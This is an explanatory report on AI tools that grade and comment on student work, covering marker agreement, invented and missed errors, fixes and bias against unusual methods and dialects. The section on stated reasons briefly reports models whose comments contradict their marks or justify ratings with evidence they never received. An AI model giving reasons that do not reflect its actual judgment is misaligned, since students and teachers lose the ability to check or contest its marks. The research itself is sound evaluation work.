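The figures for the questions may be too favorable, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers and real students make different mistakes. The AI's essay result was poor, but the human markers did no better. Five of them marked 55 scripts, each with five short essays, and the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054.

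That figure limits how closely any marker can match the average of the human marks. If two markers' marks correlate at r, the average of k markers has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.22 for five markers and r = 0.054. Even a flawless marker's expected correlation with that average would be only about 0.47, the square root of 0.22. A sixth human like the other five would reach about 0.11. The average of the models' marks reached 0.09, so on this task the models ranked essays about as poorly as one more human marker would.

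Yeadon and colleagues then added five example scripts with their marks, from very weak to very strong. The models' average mark rose from 52 without examples to 64, close to the human average of 66. The average error of the five models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 marks, less than the 6.8 marks that typically separated two human markers. The examples brought the models' marks into the right range, but the models were no better at ranking the essays. Because the human markers agreed so little, a tool that gave every script 66 would have had an average error of only about 2.3 marks, lower than the models' error. Like the grader that always gives 3, this tool wouldn't distinguish strong essays from weak ones, yet a vendor could present its error as better than human.

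But how much human graders disagree can depend on the rubric. When Tang and colleagues' four instructors used a loose rubric, their agreement on middling answers was 0.28. With a checklist that tied points to particular steps, it was 0.89 on a second set of answers. The first figure comes from three answers, and the two sets were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a checklist is worth trying before a school blames its teachers or its tool. An essay is harder to break into steps than a physics derivation, though, and a checklist for essays may leave out the originality the teacher wants to reward.

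Where the work has a single correct answer, disagreement between models can also show which marks to check. On the school and textbook questions without solutions, the fifth of answers on which the five models differed most accounted for 59 percent of the total error. If a human marked those, the average error on the rest would be 6.5 percent of the available marks, compared with 12.7 percent across all the answers. This method worked much less well on the university exam questions. On the essays it did worse than picking scripts at random, so a tool that flags "uncertain" essays may send teachers to the wrong ones.

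The English essays in Sunkavalli's study were easier to judge. The two trained raters' marks correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the task, and the best models' marks correlated with one of those raters' at 0.51 to 0.69. On the long narratives, a model agreed with that rater more closely than the other human did. On the other tasks, the models agreed less closely than the second human because of their own shortcomings, and better models might close that gap. Once a model matches the second human's agreement, human marks can no longer show whether it has improved, and the remaining disagreement is a limit of grading itself.

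Disagreement between markers does much less to hide how harshly a model marks, because the markers' random differences average out over many essays. The five physics markers could not agree on which scripts were better, but their marks averaged 66 and the models' marks averaged 52. If students' results depend on those marks, the school can correct that gap even though nobody can say which of two middling scripts deserved the higher mark.

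## Invented errors, missed errors and feedback that does not diagnose

A tool can give the same grade as the teacher and still explain it wrongly. Suppose a student's flood essay correctly blames the clearing of forests upstream but says that rain soaks into clay faster than into sand, when the reverse is true. If the tool criticizes the essay for leaving out land use, it invents an error, because the essay mentions the forests. If it lets the claim about clay pass, it misses a real error. It may also write, "Good structure, but develop your points about soil." That comment isn't false, but it doesn't tell the student that the claim about clay is wrong, so the student still believes it.

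A school needs a separate test for each of these faults, because a change that reduces one can increase another. To measure how often a tool invents errors, a teacher can run it on texts without mistakes, such as the teacher's own model answers. The teacher can then plant mistakes in the same texts, such as a false date, a wrong sum and two paragraphs that contradict each other, and count how many the tool reports. To test the diagnosis, the teacher can read the comments without the essays and try to name what each student has misunderstood. The test for invented errors needs the most material, because a school can be 95 percent confident that the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100 correct statements only after it has checked about 300 without a false alarm.

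### How often comments are wrong

In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam on a platform called StudyLabs. For each task, the platform sent GPT-4 the question, the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, and GPT-4 wrote a comment. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 comments, or 7 percent. They counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student as an error, which raises the figure. But only one of them read every comment, and a colleague checked just the flagged ones, so the count leaves out any error the first reader missed.

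About 11 percent of the comments on wrong answers, where students needed help, contained an error, compared with just under 3 percent of those on correct answers. In the course survey, 93 percent of respondents rated the comments useful, so student satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy.

Fewer than five of the 167 faulty comments contained inventions, such as birds and fish in a table about owners of dogs and cats. Four repeated mistakes account for more than half of the total. In 34 comments, GPT-4 took the quartiles from an earlier table, although the exam had just introduced a new one. In 30, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household has children) as the number of children. In 14, it showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another. In 10, it rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the solution gave "30 cents." Better software around the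 model could have prevented some of these mistakes, for example by sending the right table with each question. The study used a GPT-4 version from 2023, so the 7 percent figure may not hold for current models.

Newer models seem to do better, but the evidence is thin. Zhou and colleagues (discussed in the previous section) spot-checked Grok's comments on graduate reading reports and found no factual errors. They suggest that hallucination may no longer be a serious problem for such tasks. However, they don't state how many comments they checked, and they would need 42 without an error to rule out the Munich rate of 7 percent.

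A tool that marks more strictly than people may be inventing errors or finding ones that people missed. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025) compared AI and human grading of homework from ten astronomy students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra deductions were mostly for real mistakes that the human graders had missed, such as matrix operations done the wrong way round. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, sometimes took off many points for acceptable plot design choices. The researchers judged these cases themselves. The human graders were senior undergraduates, so experienced markers might have missed fewer errors.

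A tool can also find a real mistake and overstate its importance. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini and two groups of teaching assistants graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem. On the last part, the graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution in 93 percent of cases, but the model matched either group in only 33 percent. The model often found a real mistake but chose a lower rubric level than the assistants did. A tester who counts these disagreements as invented errors will look for the wrong fix, because the fault is in how severely the model judges mistakes.

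### Errors that tools miss

Fobizz's tool missed the same false claim in all five runs, and several later studies also report missed errors. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could mark comments on their programs as poor. Twelve of the marked comments reported a problem in code that followed the course's own examples. Seven reported no problem although the program was failing its tests. Another three were correct, and the students later used the advice. Because students chose which comments to rate, these counts don't give an error rate.

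A single comment can report an error that doesn't exist and miss a real one. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two experienced instructors checked 30 model-written explanations of errors in beginners' programs. Of the 30, 28 identified at least one real error, but half contained a false statement and a third missed an error. Only ten were completely correct.

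One cause of missed errors is that models are trained mostly on correct work. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) tested image-reading models by asking them what images of students' math work showed. When a model wrongly described incorrect work, its description matched what most correct solutions showed 29 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of these matches will be coincidence, because a question has few plausible answers. Still, a grading tool that mistakes a faulty graph for the correct one will give full marks and praise the student for a step that isn't there.

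Human graders miss errors too. When the graduate and undergraduate assistants in the proof study disagreed, it was often because one of them had overlooked a mistake. Missed errors are therefore partly a problem with grading in general, so a school should test its own markers on scripts with the same planted mistakes before it judges the tool's result.

### Comments that list gaps and scores that move together

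A comment can be free of errors and still not help. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared teachers' comments with those of three low-cost models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemini) on 3,041 answers by computer science students in Spain to 50 open questions. Each model received the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer. Zhao, Jiao and Xu then searched the comments for typical wording, such as "lack" and "missing" for gaps and "confus" and "incorrect" for misconceptions.

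| Share of comments with | Teachers | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 64% | 78–87% |
| Missing content | 78% | 60–89% |
| A misconception | 15% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion | 16% | 75–92% |

The gap was wider for the weakest answers, which teachers had given 0 to 2 points out of 10. Teachers pointed to a misconception in 31.5 percent of these, while the models still did so in only 5 to 7 percent and included praise in about half. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' comments check off what the answer covered but rarely explain what the student got wrong.

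The size of the gap is uncertain because the word search can miss corrections. For example, "Clay drains slowly, so the rain runs off" corrects a misconception without using any of the listed words. Teachers also wrote longer comments, about 59 words compared with the models' 23 to 28, which left more room for every kind of remark. But the models made far more suggestions than the teachers, so length can't be the whole explanation.

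Better instructions might fix much of this. The Munich platform prompted GPT-4 for clear explanations suited to the student's level. When Herklotz and colleagues coded 276 of the resulting comments by hand, 97 percent explained why the answer was right or wrong, and 44 percent explained the underlying concept. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that language models need not produce bare checklists. The Munich comments also varied a lot for the same answer. For example, some comments on a fully correct answer to a multiple-choice question explained why the remaining option was wrong, and others did not.

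Many tools also give a score for each criterion. In the Spanish data, the models scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, but the scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. For Qwen, the reasoning and terminology scores together predicted about 98 percent of the variation in the coverage score. The three scores together explained 61 to 64 percent of the variation in teachers' grades, which was no improvement on the 62 to 66 percent explained by the models' single total. A student who gets 6 for reasoning and 7 for terminology has therefore learned almost nothing about which to work on.

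Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences each separate judgment. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by W. Li and others that found the same tendency in models asked to judge several criteria at once. They also cite a 2026 study by Kucia and others, in which models agreed with people more closely on a single overall mark than on separate criteria. The Spanish teachers gave only one grade per answer, so nobody knows how closely their scores on separate criteria would have correlated. Some correlation is legitimate because students who reason well usually know the terms.

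The halo effect isn't total, since Edaira gave the pool story no points for content but some for language. That story was an extreme case, and a school can run a harder test by taking a good essay and damaging one quality, for example by removing the counterargument or adding twenty spelling mistakes. Only the matching score should fall. If others fall too, the vendor can try scoring each criterion in a separate request, so that earlier scores aren't in the model's input. The essay's other qualities may still influence each score.

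### Does theory make invented errors inevitable?

People often cite several proofs about hallucination as evidence that invented errors will never go away. What these proofs imply for a grading tool depends on their assumptions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. The paper proves that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would confuse the two. A model can learn facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, only by seeing them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof holds even if the training text contains no errors. It assumes that the model's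 probabilities match the frequencies in that text, which the first stage of training aims for.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know," but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives the example of a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

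By this account, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it isn't very useful.

The argument about rare facts applies to some of a grading tool's comments. Suppose a student writes that the river last flooded the town in 1987. The model's training text may mention this once or never, so if the tool calls the date wrong, it is guessing. The tool can check whether the essay mentions land use, because the essay is in the prompt, but models can still get such questions wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered 2 or 3 in all ten tries. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly, so errors about the student's own text can become much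 rarer as models improve.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the more sweeping claim that no language model can avoid hallucinating. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output for an input. The proof lists every possible model and every possible question, then chooses correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model is wrong about the second question, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a variation of the proof makes each one wrong about infinitely many.

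The proof does not establish how often a model is wrong. A tool that failed only on essays longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many essays, but no student would submit one. The proof also constructs its correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and the definition does not allow a model to abstain. It covers any program expected to answer every question, so it can't show that a language model is a worse grader than other software.

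In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that language models will make errors on infinitely many inputs, but prove that the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as desired, given enough good training data and a suitable training method. They argue that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the method is the cause. The result is reassuring only in principle, because it doesn't guarantee that enough data exists for marking history essays.

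Engineering can therefore reduce invented errors about the student's text, and the theorems don't make them inevitable. There is an inherent limit when the tool lacks the information. If neither the prompt nor the training text contains the date of the flood, a model working alone can only guess or abstain.

### Why a small error rate can spoil many reports

Even if a tool rarely misjudges a statement, a large share of the errors it reports can still be invented, because most statements in student work are correct. Suppose a set of essays contains 2,000 checkable statements, of which 200 are wrong. The tool finds 80 percent of the wrong ones, or 160, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 1,800 correct ones, or 36. It therefore reports 196 errors, of which 18 percent are invented.

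If a second check removes three quarters of the false alarms and, by mistake, a tenth of the correct reports, 9 of the remaining 153 reports (6 percent) are invented errors, but the tool misses 56 real errors instead of 40. The last two columns of the table show the same tool with a stronger class, which made only 50 mistakes in 2,000 statements.

| | 200 wrong: tool alone | 200 wrong: with second check | 50 wrong: tool alone | 50 wrong: with second check |
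|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors reported | 160 | 144 | 40 | 36 |
| Invented errors reported | 36 | 9 | 39 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are invented | 18% | 6% | 49% | 21% |
| Real errors missed | 40 | 56 | 10 | 14 |

The tool is no worse with the stronger class, but half of the errors it reports there are invented because the students make fewer real ones. A vendor's figure for the share of reported errors that are real therefore applies only to classes that make about as many mistakes as the one in the vendor's test. Schools should instead ask what share of real errors the tool finds and what share of correct statements it wrongly flags.

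Because the 2 percent applies to each statement, a flawless essay with 20 checkable statements has a 33 percent chance of being marked with at least one invented error. With the second check, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

### What the fixes remove

The easiest fix is to let the tool report that it found no errors. Some prompts don't allow this. Zhou and colleagues' prompt had a required field for improvements, so Grok had to suggest some for every report, however good. A vendor can make such a field optional and allow "no error found" as an answer. In the proof study, teaching assistants complained about long comments on correct proofs, and one thought the extra explanation the model requested was unnecessary. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, also proposes that a system should report when it can't tell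 whether a solution is correct.

A vendor can also tell the model how sure it must be before it reports an error. Kalai and colleagues suggest a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. In their 2026 experiment, four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But when a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Telling a model to report only errors it is more than 75 percent sure of will therefore reduce false alarms, but nobody should expect the remaining reports to be 75 percent reliable. The experiment's questions were about obscure facts, and models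 may judge their certainty better when the evidence is in the prompt.

Ordinary software can check quotations. The tool has to copy the exact passage that contains each alleged error, and the software searches the student's text for it and deletes the report if the passage isn't there. This takes very little computing and removes every invented quotation. It can't catch a wrong criticism attached to a correct quotation, or an error the model missed. Fewer than five of the 167 faulty comments in Munich contained inventions, so a quotation check would have removed very few of them. With handwriting, the software compares the quotation with the model's own transcription, so a misread word passes the check. An alleged omission has no passage to quote, so the tool can instead search for the supposedly missing content in a separate request before it reports the gap.

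For programming tasks, the tool can run the student's code and put the results into the prompt. A model that receives a list of failed tests should be much less likely to report that nothing is wrong, as it did in the seven comments that students complained about. If all the tests pass, the tool can withhold any comment saying that the program gives wrong results. Tests show only that a program fails, so the model still has to explain why, and its explanation can be false.

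Computer algebra, software that manipulates formulas exactly, does the same job for mathematics. It can confirm that two formulas for chi-squared are equivalent, and a numerical comparison that handles units and rounding would have accepted 0.3021 euros as 30 cents. A short program could have calculated the quartiles from the right table. But the model has to translate the student's work into a form the software can read, and it may correct a mistake in the process, as the models that misread students' images did. The vendor can reduce this risk by asking the student to confirm the translated formula.

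Reference answers help, as they did in Yeadon and colleagues' physics tests, but they don't solve the problem. In Munich, GPT-4 had the correct solutions and still made all the errors described above, one of them because it followed the solution's wording too literally. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports a similar problem, though in models that are now more than a year old.

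### Using a second model as a check

A second model, or a second request to the same one, can filter the reports in the first response. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, the same trade-off as in the base-rate calculation.

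Comparing drafts works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In Munich, about half of the comments on the quartile task used the old table. If each draft independently had a one-in-two chance of making this mistake, two drafts would both be wrong a quarter of the time, both be right a quarter of the time and differ half the time. The tool would show no comment when they differed, and half of the comments it did show would still be wrong. If only a fifth of drafts contained the mistake, about 6 percent of the comments shown would be wrong. Comparing drafts therefore works well against occasional mistakes but badly against those the model tends to repeat, and vendors should test the two kinds separately.

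The proof study used a different design, in which two copies of o3-mini each wrote a draft and a third chose the better one. This can only help when at least one draft is right. It also relies on the third copy's general judgment of quality, which may not suit students. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models tended to overrate feedback that covered a lot of information or contained arrows and symbols. A checker with this bias may choose the draft with more invented errors. A narrower question is safer, such as whether a particular sentence contains a particular mistake, with only the passage and the claim in the prompt.

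### Whether the stated reasons explain the grade

Students and parents will read the tool's comment as the reason for the mark, but the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that the comment describes how the model arrived at the mark. A comment written after the mark can't have influenced it. Even when the comment comes first, the mark can depend on features of the essay that the comment doesn't mention, such as length.

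There is direct evidence of mismatches. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, a model gave a score of 0 although its own comments listed partial credit. The 14 chi-squared comments in Munich showed one formula and explained a different calculation. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, models that rated feedback sometimes justified their ratings with evidence the experiment had never given them. Such a justification can't be a true account of the rating, at least as a reader would understand it. These studies found the mismatches while looking at something else, so they show that mismatches happen but not how often.

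A school can test the reasons a tool gives for a mark by acting on them. If the comment gives a missing counterargument as the reason for a low mark, the teacher adds a good one, changes nothing else and has the tool grade both versions several times. If the reason is real, the mark should rise. With FelloFish's typical variation, the averages of four gradings before and four after could differ by about 5 points by chance, so only a larger change counts as evidence. The teacher should also change something the comment doesn't mention, for example replacing plain words with more impressive ones. If that changes the mark more than the counterargument did, the comment doesn't give the real reason. The revision loops that Mühlhoff and Quägwer ran on Edaira were a rough version of this test, without the repeated gradings.

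Engineering can fix part of this problem. When ordinary software adds up the model's decisions on individual criteria, as in Schaus and Ronval's system, those decisions fully explain the total, because nothing else can affect it. This would have prevented the score of 0 in the exam study. It does not explain why the model decided that a particular criterion was not met, and a model working alone can answer that only by generating more text.

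A teacher's explanation may not describe how the teacher reached a mark either, but the school can ask the teacher to justify it from the script. Schools can hold a grading tool to the same standard. When a student appeals, the school needs a passage, a criterion and a reason that a teacher can check and, if necessary, reject. It doesn't need to know what happened inside the model.

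## Good answers that the tool does not expect

An accurate comment from a tool can still lose a student marks unfairly. Suppose a teacher asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. The teacher expects students to call one side x, write the area as x(10 − x), set the derivative 10 − 2x to zero, and get x = 5 and an area of 25. One student writes, "The sides add up to 10, so call them 5 + d and 5 − d. The area is 25 − d², which is largest when d = 0, so the answer is 25." This answer is complete and correct. If the tool comments that the student did not differentiate, that is true, but the teacher didn't ask for a derivative.

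AI graders can also misjudge original essays, unusual mistakes, and writing by second-language learners or dialect speakers. The tool may be following a rubric or sample answer that doesn't cover what the student did, and the school or vendor can fix that. Or the model may be less reliable on text unlike its training data, a problem that comes from how models learn and that rewriting the rubric doesn't remove.

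### A rubric that allows one method

The teacher's solution to the rectangle problem could easily turn into this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Student's answer, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the area as x(10 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| Differentiates the area | 1 | 0 |
| Solves 10 − 2x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States that the largest area is 25 | 1 | 1 |

A tool or teacher that follows the rubric exactly gives the student 1 point out of 4. A more capable model might only follow it more closely. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), on marking in engineering courses, warns that comparing answers with a model solution can penalize unconventional but sound reasoning, though it bases this on earlier literature and doesn't test it.

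### Text that the model rarely meets

McCoy and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the other cause in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51 percent of the time if the message was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent if it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better but was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text. Grading differs because a mark such as "3" is never unlikely text. But a model that reasons before it marks has to follow the student's steps, and an unusual step may be harder to follow.

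A school can test for both causes with about five questions. For each one, a teacher writes a correct answer by the expected method, a correct answer by another method, and a wrong answer by that other method. The wrong answer shows whether the tool gives high marks to any unfamiliar method. If the tool gives the unusual correct answer a lower mark than the expected one over several runs, the teacher adds the unusual method to the model answer and has the tool grade it again. If the mark rises, the missing method was the cause. If it stays low, the model is probably misreading the answer or not using the added method.

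### The trial at Passau

The law faculty at the University of Passau in Germany had three AI tools mark a civil-law practice exam that students wrote on June 27, 2026. According to the university's *FAQ zur KI-Korrektur*, 145 of the 166 students agreed to AI marking in addition to the usual human marking. Afterward, 50 of the 145 and 31 people who had not taken part filled in an anonymous questionnaire, whose results are in the university's *Evaluation KI-Korrektur* (2026).

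The participants mostly liked the tools. Of the 50, 34 wanted only AI marking in future and 8 wanted only human marking. People who hadn't taken part were evenly split, at 41 percent each. The participants gave the human marking 1.94 stars overall and the three tools between 3.57 and 4.13. But they complained that the tools followed the model solution too rigidly and sometimes marked defensible alternatives as wrong. The faculty doesn't say how many such complaints there were, and the students were judging the marks on their own work, so the trial can't show how often the tools rejected defensible answers.

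One student reported that two tools marked it as an error to reject a provision of the Civil Code (§ 346 IV), although the model solution described this position as defensible. One of the two repeated the criticism at every later step that depended on this position. If the report is accurate, adding alternatives to a model solution won't always be enough, because these tools were given the alternative and still didn't accept it. Another student thought one tool was too generous in giving full points for an approach that the model solution, the human marker and the other two tools did not treat as equivalent. A third was criticized for a structure learned in a Passau course. The vendor could fix that by including the course's guidance in the prompt.

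The faculty accepts that human markers also mark defensible answers wrong. It pays outside markers 12.80 euros per script, and file data indicate that some spent 20 minutes or less marking a five-hour exam. The students' low rating of human marking is therefore a rating of hurried marking, and a careful examiner might do better.

According to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading law exams, German law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student argues it consistently. A weakly argued alternative may still earn fewer points than a strong one. Examiners also must not count an error twice by deducting points for later steps that are wrong only because of it. Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on either requirement. In BenGER, a collection of German case solutions, an AI grader and the human graders disagreed most about presentation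 and about results that students reached by reasoning that differed from the reference solution.

### What controlled tests show

A direct test would have a tool grade correct answers of similar quality, some using common methods and others rare ones, and compare the marks. There seem to be no published tests of this kind for mathematics, programming or essays, but some studies come close.

In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues instructed the models to credit correct alternative methods that were not in the solution. Human markers gave full marks to 652 of the 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Of these, all five models gave zero to 9 when the prompt had no solution and to 12 when it included the correct one. With the solution, the number of wrong answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. The solution gave the models an exact target, which helped them catch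 wrong numbers but not accept rough estimates, differently rounded results or explanations in other words. For example, all five rejected 9.361 yards where the solution had 9.4.

These unanimous zeros were rare, under 2 percent of the correct answers, and the change from 9 to 12 could be chance. The prompt with the solution also told the models to be strict, so the solution may not be the only reason for the change. The count leaves out answers that lost only some of their marks and answers that only some of the models rejected. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and are probably less varied than real students' work.

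Mahinpei and colleagues found that o3-mini sometimes gave a lower rubric level to proofs that differed significantly in approach from the instructor's solution, which was in the prompt. They don't report how many of the 30 students this affected.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how models mark real and machine-written answers. They took 224 high-school exam answers to 14 problems and had language models, acting as students, write another 224 for the same problems. Experts marked both sets, and four models then marked them with the reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The table shows how often each model's mark was at least 2 points away from the expert's.

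| Model | Machine-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second expert marked 50 of the students' answers and never differed from the first by 2 or more points, so unclear marking rules can't explain the errors. Mao and colleagues suggest that the students' reasoning was less familiar to the models. When they had a small model predict the next step in faulty solutions, it gave the students' steps a much lower probability than the machine-written ones (0.11 against 0.33 on their measure). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the small model wasn't one of the graders, and the two sets of answers may also have differed in how hard they were to mark.

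The study doesn't show that unusual correct answers lose marks. The researchers had a category for failing to recognize a valid insight, but none of the 64 student answers that Gemini misjudged by 2 points or more fell into it. In 26 of them, Gemini misjudged how serious an error was, often because it gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18, the error came from skipped steps or unusual formatting.

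The leniency matters most for rare misconceptions. Suppose another student answers the rectangle question with "All rectangles with a perimeter of 20 have the same area, and the square is easiest, so 25." The number is correct despite the false reasoning. A tool that credits the result and is lenient about the reasoning could award most of the marks, and the student would go on believing that perimeter determines area.

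### The rectangle answer under five fixes

The simplest remedy is to give the tool several reference answers. The teacher could add one that rewrites the area as 25 − (x − 5)². The student's d equals x − 5, so a tool can match the answer to this method and award points for its steps. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for olympiad proofs. The system groups known solutions by similarity, finds the group closest to the proof, divides a solution from that group into steps, spreads 7 points over them and then grades the proof. On one set of proofs, the average error was 2.32 points without a reference solution and between 1.26 and 1.50 with this system, depending on the version. Adding the closest solution without building a rubric from it reduced the error only to 2.27.

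Models wrote all the proofs in that study. The gain was mainly in partial credit, since the simple grader could already separate complete proofs from incomplete ones. Three of the five steps need to run only once per problem, which limits the computation required. The faculty at Passau also plans to have AI help write model solutions that cover more approaches. But no list of approaches is complete, and a student who proves the result by cutting up paper rectangles would still not match any of the listed solutions.

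The rubric can instead describe what a solution has to achieve. The rectangle criteria would become "writes the area using one unknown," "chooses a valid way to find its largest value," "carries it out correctly" and "states 25," and the student would get 4 out of 4. Hajizada and colleagues automated this for their machine learning course. A model drafts a rubric from the instructor's solution, and a second request loosens any criterion that only the instructor's approach would meet. The grading prompt leaves out the instructor's solution so the model doesn't favor that approach. Instructors spent 15 to 30 minutes per assignment reviewing the rubric.

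They didn't compare marks with and without the loosening, so its effect is unknown. Open-ended questions remained the hardest to grade. With a looser rubric, the model also has to judge whether a method is valid. The student who thinks that all the rectangles have the same area is a good test of whether it can. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a tool that marks with both a fixed and a flexible rubric and gives the student the higher mark. The rectangle answer would get 4 instead of 1, but students would also get the higher mark when it is a mistake.

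Following the student's own approach gets harder when questions depend on one another. Hajizada and colleagues grade linked questions in one request, so that the model can judge a later answer against the student's earlier choices and count a repeated mistake once. Without such a rule, a small slip can lose many marks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a valid coordinate solution in which the student model mislabeled one point. The grader then treated every later step that used that point as unjustified.

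Nagl gives an example of a problem that no prompt can settle. Question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student can defensibly answer no. If the total stays at 10, that student loses 6 points for a permitted answer. If the tool rescales the total to 4, a shorter piece of work can earn full marks. The examiner has to decide how to treat such students, and the tool can then apply that rule.

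The model could also solve the problem before it sees the student's answer. On the rectangle problem, it would probably use calculus and get 25, which would confirm the result even if the teacher's key had a typo. Nagl cites research in which models without a reference agreed with experts only on questions the models could answer themselves, so this step helps mainly on problems the model can solve. But the model's own solution may become one more reference that the student has to match. Mahdavi and colleagues also point out that solving a problem one way doesn't tell a grader how much credit to give an unfinished attempt that uses another method. If the student had stopped at 25 − d², the calculus solution wouldn't show that only one line was missing.

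Asking the model to continue from the student's last line doesn't seem to make marking more accurate. When Mao and colleagues had the model continue unclear work in the student's own direction before scoring, the share of marks at least 2 points off rose from 28.7 to 33.9 percent. With a prompt that added a separate verification stage, the share was 34.8 percent. These increases could be chance, but neither prompt helped. After 72 badly marked answers were rewritten in a standard format, 89 percent of them were still marked at least 2 points off, so untidy presentation wasn't the main problem. For the rectangle, computer algebra is a safer check, because it can confirm that (5 + d)(5 − d) equals 25 − d² whatever method the student used.

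A tool can also group a whole class's answers by method. Suppose that 22 of 30 students used calculus, 5 rewrote the area as a square, 2 tried several rectangles and 1 used 5 + d. The teacher spends only a few minutes setting the maximum mark for each method, and the tool applies it to everyone in that group. The tool still has to check each answer line by line, because a student who wrote 25 + d² by mistake would be in the same group as the one who wrote 25 − d². Mahdavi and colleagues grouped reference solutions, not students' answers, so their results support this approach only indirectly. Grouping also rules out instant feedback, because it has to wait until everyone has handed in their work.

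The student who used 5 + d is alone in a group, which is a reason to show the answer to the teacher. *CLAWS* (2025), a study of creativity in machine-written solutions, uses a two-stage check that a grading tool could copy. Two models first decide whether a solution is valid, and only solutions that both accept are then classified as typical or creative compared with known solutions. A grading tool could pass valid but unusual answers to the teacher, along with any on which the two models disagree. The faculty at Passau plans a similar AI filter for scripts that differ strongly from the model solution or from the other students' work.

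Comparing an answer with the rest of the class has an advantage over asking the model how sure it is, because the model may report high confidence in a wrong mark for an unfamiliar method. This comparison will also flag off-topic and nearly empty answers, so the teacher will see some scripts that need no special care. With these fixes, a tool can handle the methods the teacher has foreseen and give fewer wrong marks for unforeseen ones.

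### Second-language writers and dialect speakers

Both causes also affect students whose language differs from the standard. If a history rubric reserves points for standard grammar, that is the school's choice, and the school can change it. But changing the rubric won't help when the model misunderstands a sentence because it is in a dialect.

There is good reason to expect the second problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) argues that written dialect is probably underrepresented in training text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave a higher probability to standard American English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. The second stage of training may add to this. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which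 learn to predict which answers people prefer and are then used to train language models. They were about 4 percent less accurate on average for African American Language than for mainstream English. None of these studies involved marking schoolwork, so they show a likely cause but not its effect on grades.

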